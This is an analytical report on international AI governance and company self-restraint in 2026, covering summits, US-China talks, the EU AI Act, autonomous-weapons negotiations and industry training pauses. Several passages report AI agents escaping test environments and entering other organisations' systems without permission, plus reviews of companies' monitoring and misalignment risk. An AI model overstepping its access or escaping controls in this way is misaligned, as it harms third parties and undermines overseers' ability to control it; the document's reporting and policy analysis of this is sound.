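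In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. If a treaty followed that warning as slowly as the Montreal Protocol followed warnings about the ozone layer, governments would agree on one in 2036. At the recent pace of AI progress, a treaty drafted for today's systems would be badly out of date by then. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, which gave slow negotiations time to catch up.

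The comparison depends on which warning is counted as the first. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and counting from then, AI has already taken far longer than ozone. Governments also move much faster after a shock. They signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, the United Nations Security Council ordered every country to stop the financing of terrorism. Baker and colleagues think an AI-assisted terrorist attack or a near-disaster might have a similar effect.

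However, even in a crisis, no one could develop new chips in 17 days. Ansari cites estimates that the special hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started now, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make tracking harder. This is a strong reason to develop the hardware before anyone has agreed to use it.

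An agreement could also allow its limit to change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise the limit, and lower it when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less computing power. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in a similar way as they learned more about ozone. But they had substitutes for CFCs by then, whereas each cut in an AI limit would make it apply to more companies and universities, giving more of them a reason to object.

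### The nuclear analogy

Much of this thinking about inspections comes from experience with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of peaceful and military uses, and the rivalry between great powers. The most practical similarity is that both technologies need something physical that is hard to make. Governments can monitor enriched uranium and advanced chips even though they can't inspect every physicist or programmer.

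The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Anyone with a released model can copy it at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed the world what an atomic bomb could do. No comparable event has demonstrated the dangers of AI, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is.

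Scholars also disagree about why nuclear inspections work. Klyman and Piliero say nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. Vaynman and Volpe say peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, and the historical record supports them. In 1963, American intelligence called the early stages of a plutonium bomb programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the army and the economy. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

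If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI will be easier to inspect when the largest training runs take place in buildings used for nothing else. A government could help by keeping military work and ordinary cloud services out of those buildings. The trade-off would also be milder where private companies own the sites and the press can report on them freely, which is truer of the United States than of China.

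Vermeer concludes that a nuclear-style system would suit AI only if dangerous AI requires great resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely available, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, for instance as a warning. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a rival will reject any AI agreement that preserves another country's lead. Hatz's review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it probably makes the comparison look more useful than a wider survey would.

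Klyman and Piliero, like Vaynman and Volpe, would focus more on limiting how states use AI than on limiting what AI they have. They cite the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, though neither gave up any ships. Governments can often check such a promise without entering a rival's data centres. But they can respond only after the rival breaks it, which would be too late if the first violation caused a catastrophe.

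## What governments have agreed on AI

By December 2026, no international agreement limited how powerful an AI anyone could build, so inspectors would have had no agreed limit to check. Governments had signed declarations and started talks, and the European Union had passed a law with heavy fines. Some of these steps are binding, but many aren't.

### Four summits

The first global summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Both the United States and China signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments have held three more summits since. None of the declarations is legally binding.

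| Summit | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models, and experts began a regular report on AI's risks. |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, but not China; 16 companies made separate promises | Most of the companies published safety plans. |
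| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Switzerland agreed to host the next summit in 2027. |

In Seoul, governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risk before they met in Paris. They had agreed on none by then and still haven't. This is a serious gap because Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that groups cooperate much better when they know where the danger begins.

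The AI summits have attracted many signatories but required little of them. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but the main subject moved from catastrophic risk to sharing the benefits of AI, which is easier to agree on.

### The American and Chinese texts

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could achieve more than a declaration by eighty countries. American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced no results for two years. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

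The U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but they described it differently. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump prefers the new term, but Xinhua's report doesn't use it.

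The difference in wording could let a government avoid reporting an accident by saying that the model involved wasn't a "superintelligence", a term researchers normally use for AI that far surpasses humans. Trump seems to use the term for AI in general, so this may never happen, but neither government has published a definition.

They also haven't said how the incident channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they should report or what either side should do after an alert. The article also describes an incident from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during training and testing inside the company. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached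 patients' records. It is unclear whether the American government would have had to tell Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

A government might prefer to keep quiet about an accident. Suppose that admitting it would do the government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that staying silent would do 10 units of harm if the other side found out and suspected an attack. The government should then report it if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the other side would use the admission to justify sanctions, raising the harm from reporting to 6 units, the chance of discovery would have to be above 60%. A promise not to punish prompt reports would therefore make the channel more useful. American aviation has a similar rule, under which pilots who quickly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty.

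Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China refused a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

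### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round of US-China talks to cover methods of testing AI and an alert channel for serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed more specific tasks: agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then deciding which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side doesn't report them. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to tackle specific issues in November.

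It is unclear whether this dialogue took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a photo caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), officials had already held a first round during trade talks shortly before the September summit.

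Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

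Bessent was more definite the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it wouldn't cover a drone that picks out and kills one soldier, because that isn't a major military operation. "Involved" could also mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button when a machine recommends one.

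The United States and China continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The dialogue may still be sincere, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles while building more of them. But the continued rivalry suggests that, for now, both governments are trying to reduce the risk of accidents in the race and have no plan to slow it down.

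### Laws with penalties

The European Union has gone furthest in making rules that companies must obey. Its AI Act took effect in stages from 2024 and bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they train them. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it could cause large-scale harm. Developers can still train such models, but they must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

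Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

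The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The list shows that such incidents can be defined in law, though American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether this definition suits them.

The EU's AI Act may soon face its first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. If they are right, Europe's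 strictest AI rules don't cover one of the most dangerous stages of development. The Commission could reply that the exemption shouldn't protect a company once its tests affect other people's computers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply this to private companies. The treaty binds signatories only once they ratify it, and it needed five ratifications to take effect.

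Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty restricts how armies use AI. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The treaty excludes national defence, and its members don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Governments have been more willing to bind companies than themselves, so neither text offers much reassurance to someone who mainly fears what governments will do with AI.

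Some national and state governments also have binding rules. Since 2023, China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment. Since 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. China's rules show that a government can control its AI companies when it wants to, but China also uses the rules to censor chatbots' answers about politics.

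### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

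Starting with a small group can help, since Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties with fewer negotiating parties tended to have larger effects. But the Paris Call's small group leaves out both countries that lead in AI, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when to allow a test. The Call could still be useful if the alerts work, because companies that learn of a rival's accident can check their own systems for the same fault.

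The United Nations has wider membership but less power over AI companies. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can impose rules. The American government objected to the panel. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would have more allies there than in a small group led by Western countries, though it may also believe that every country should have a say.

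On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue it. Governments have also made little progress toward an earlier deadline he set. In 2023 he asked them to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and they haven't begun to negotiate one.

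### A proposal to ban superintelligence

Some American politicians want the United States to act without waiting for other countries. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee AI. The bill would also ban systems that have the "precursor" traits it lists. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that this would make existing AI illegal.

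The lists are meant to address the risk that a ban on superintelligence alone would apply too late, because a company could break it by accident and have no way to undo the result. But a ban broad enough to stop a company well before that point will also ban useful systems. The bill hasn't become law, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would veto it. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress would be a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

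A national ban would also leave other countries free to continue. Its effect on Americans' safety would depend on how far China followed and how likely a disaster was. The same conditions determine whether restraint is rational for either country. The United States does, however, have unusual influence because its companies lead the field and design most AI chips.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

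Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer than they have discussed frontier AI. They first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed reliably at soldiers. In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely in battle, so a ban on autonomous weapons seemed possible.

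The talks produced a list of principles in 2019 but no treaty. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2021, Russia, India and the United States opposed negotiating a binding treaty. The American and Russian governments have argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 98 countries supported a binding agreement on these weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban.

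Delegates at the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva negotiated through the last night and gave up shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that blamed Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both Russia and the United States. The conference agreed only that countries should work by consensus on an instrument that might contain no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) calls the result a minimal consensus.

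When the talks began, autonomous weapons were mostly an idea, though some ships and bases had guns that could shoot down missiles automatically. Now both armies in Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves to a target after the operator has lost contact. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. A drone that waits for a human to approve each attack may need only new software to attack without approval, and an inspector couldn't tell the difference from the outside.

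Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, without the countries that block it. The convention agreed only weak rules on landmines in 1996, and Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, which they signed the following year. Bot Mutiny reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed in Geneva for a treaty within a year. They might get one, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and the countries that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 did so because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

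### What the public wants

Governments could not easily blame voters for this lack of progress. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, about 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Around three-quarters wanted international rules.

Americans have said much the same. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In another American poll that year, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or should never build it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned that poll, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

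In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own government, with a range from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. A median of 37% trusted the United States, and 27% trusted China. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore reduce the danger without reassuring many people in other countries.

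People can also support a rule in a survey without giving anything up. Few of these questions were about whether people would accept more expensive services, slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI in exchange for safety. And people who favour a rule may not base their vote on it, while AI companies have strong reason to lobby about the details, as Olson's theory predicts. Public opinion allows politicians to set limits, but so far it hasn't forced many of them to do so.

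### Failure, or an early stage?

One reading of this record is that coordination has failed. Governments missed their own deadline for setting risk thresholds. They haven't begun to negotiate the autonomous weapons treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026, and military use of AI remains almost entirely unrestricted. The countries that matter most stay out of the agreements with the firmest promises and join only those that contain very little.

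The other reading is that international rules usually start like this. In 1985 about twenty countries signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer. They promised to cooperate on research and exchange information but accepted no limits on CFCs. Two years later, negotiators could build on that convention when they agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. Only three years have passed since Bletchley Park, and governments had no agreement on nuclear weapons three years after Hiroshima. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable.

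Like the first ozone agreement, the framework convention on climate that governments signed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. Global emissions are now far higher, so a vague first agreement can be followed by either success or failure. Ozone diplomacy succeeded quickly because scientists found alarming damage and manufacturers could sell a substitute. AI has no substitute, but several heads of AI companies have asked governments to slow their industry down, which oil companies never did.

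A better sign is whether each agreement is more precise than the last. The summits fail this test because the later declarations were no more specific about danger than the first. The talks on autonomous weapons fail it badly after twelve years. European law meets it because the Commission gained real powers in August, although the Commission has yet to use them against a leading developer. It is too soon to judge the United States and China. A channel between them is better than no contact, and the agreement on military operations, as Bessent describes it, goes further than the one on nuclear weapons.

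The evidence therefore better supports the claim that coordination is weak than the claim that it has failed. Weak agreements that slowly improve, which would be good enough for most technologies, may not be enough for AI. Even the two years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone would be a long time at AI's present rate of progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Without either side giving up any chips, they could agree there on which incidents each must report and how soon.

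## Whether AI companies have restrained themselves

Any AI company could stop training a model tomorrow without waiting for governments to agree. Several have promised to put safety ahead of speed, and in 2026 two of them briefly stopped some of their training. A good test of such promises is whether a company gave up something it wanted, such as a release date, a sale or a lead over its rivals.

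### Promises and how well companies kept them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect trained models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed up over the following year.

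In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen companies on their commitments. They broke the commitments down into specific actions and gave each company points for those it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 53%. For protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Undisclosed actions earned no points, and companies have the most reason to keep quiet about security. They may guard their models better than the scores suggest, but outsiders can't tell.

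In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means competitors had already fixed many of the weaknesses.

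Both studies relied on what companies published, and a company can write a good policy and then ignore it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was keeping them.

Companies have also dropped promises when keeping them became a commercial disadvantage. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones.

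Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, published in 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop even if competitors did not. According to Quartz, the company attributed the change to a political climate that valued national competitiveness over precaution. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict such a change, since precautions are hardest to keep when rivals are close.

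### The call for a brake

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and warned that AI might soon design its own successors with little human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Clark and Favaro thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, but did not propose that Anthropic pause.

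They argued that if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead. A credible pause would need several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had too. Quartz reported that they admitted checking would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

That summer the American government also held back some models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The government required these delays, so they don't count as self-restraint, but they show that a leading company can withdraw its best product for weeks and recover.

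In July and August, the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

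The signatories wrote that the world lacked the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for doing so. They didn't ask any company to stop or slow down, so their request was more modest than the headlines implied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios, which suggests the statement wasn't purely a revolt by staff.

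### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic did then hold some work back.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models, due to start in November | At least six weeks, until January |
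| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training each model |

OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a company's written policy can stop its own work. OpenAI promises in its safety framework to halt development if a model reaches "critical" risk, until the company has better controls. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused after concluding that its work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI also shut down an unreleased research model. Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety rules were followed, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

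Both companies later resumed training with new controls. OpenAI introduced monitors that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

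On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all backed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

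Amodei said democracies should slow by no more than their lead over China. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public American models. If that is the right measure of the lead, his rule allows a total delay of about three months, unless China slows too.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November would use up almost half of that. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, and that more than 100 additional technical staff were moving to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's doubling time of four months, the length of task that AI can do grows by about 27% in six weeks. The delay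 is a real concession to rivals, but six weeks is a short time in which to solve a problem as hard as alignment.

The 14-day wait is a smaller step. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of its research about 16% of the time, and the company can still use the previous one. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Its main rivals have been less cautious. The day before Amodei announced these measures, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI's help in improving its models.

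### Amodei's plan for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to impose similar limits on every frontier company. He proposed five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or other outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
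3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee.
4. A company would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.
5. The government would be able to slow the frontier, including by blocking training or releases it judged too dangerous.

Under the fourth principle, a company that finishes a model every 90 days would have to keep its newest model out of research at least two-thirds of the time. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks it would delay great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

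Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

### The critics and the companies' reply

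David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits and small ones can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue of $20 billion but all of a start-up's revenue of $20 million. Congress could avoid much of this burden on start-ups by applying the rules only to very large training runs, which few of them can afford. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, and rules for those would be open to Sacks's objection.

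Anthropic gave its critics some grounds for suspicion. A draft bill that it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said the bill was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, but would have overridden so much state law that it might have been no better than nothing. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that it also made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by 30 November he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. A company that wanted only to escape state regulation would have had no reason to make that change.

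Others doubted the companies meant it. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine. He put the chance of a slowdown at zero and said Musk would never slow down. Anthropic had made the call days after confidentially filing to go public, when dramatic claims about its technology might have helped attract investors. Musk's endorsement in September and the training pauses count only slightly against Giansiracusa's prediction, because Musk endorsed an essay and no group of companies has yet slowed down together for an agreed period.

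It is also odd for companies to ask the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. In September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for Washington. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals would look like another attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reported that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause.

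The companies reply that whoever slows down alone loses ground to someone less careful. This is reasonable if the least careful company is close behind. It is also consistent to wait until everyone must slow down, just as a factory owner can sincerely support a law against pollution while continuing to pollute because his competitors do. But the wish to keep a lead doesn't explain why a company couldn't do more that would barely slow it down, such as letting outsiders publish what they find.

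Amodei adds that Anthropic has made sacrifices. Answering Calvin, he cited its support for California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay in releasing the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Its dispute with the Pentagon also cost it business. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a safe practice is workable and its rivals copy it to keep their staff and customers. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down.

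There is some evidence that one company's safety commitments encourage others to make them. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published theirs within nine months. But when the company with the best-known promise to stop on its own abandoned that promise, its rivals had less reason to make a similar one.

### Outside checks

Outsiders now know more about what happens inside these companies than they used to. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial in which METR assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies escaping control. In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models, in which it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

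METR reviewed that judgment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

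Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review, and it removed nothing. It was less open about METR's second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means the public must trust METR's account of the evidence. In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

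In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to do this for six METR staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. A law based on Amodei's third principle could remove that weakness. But nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, so even an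 inspector with full access wouldn't know exactly what to measure.

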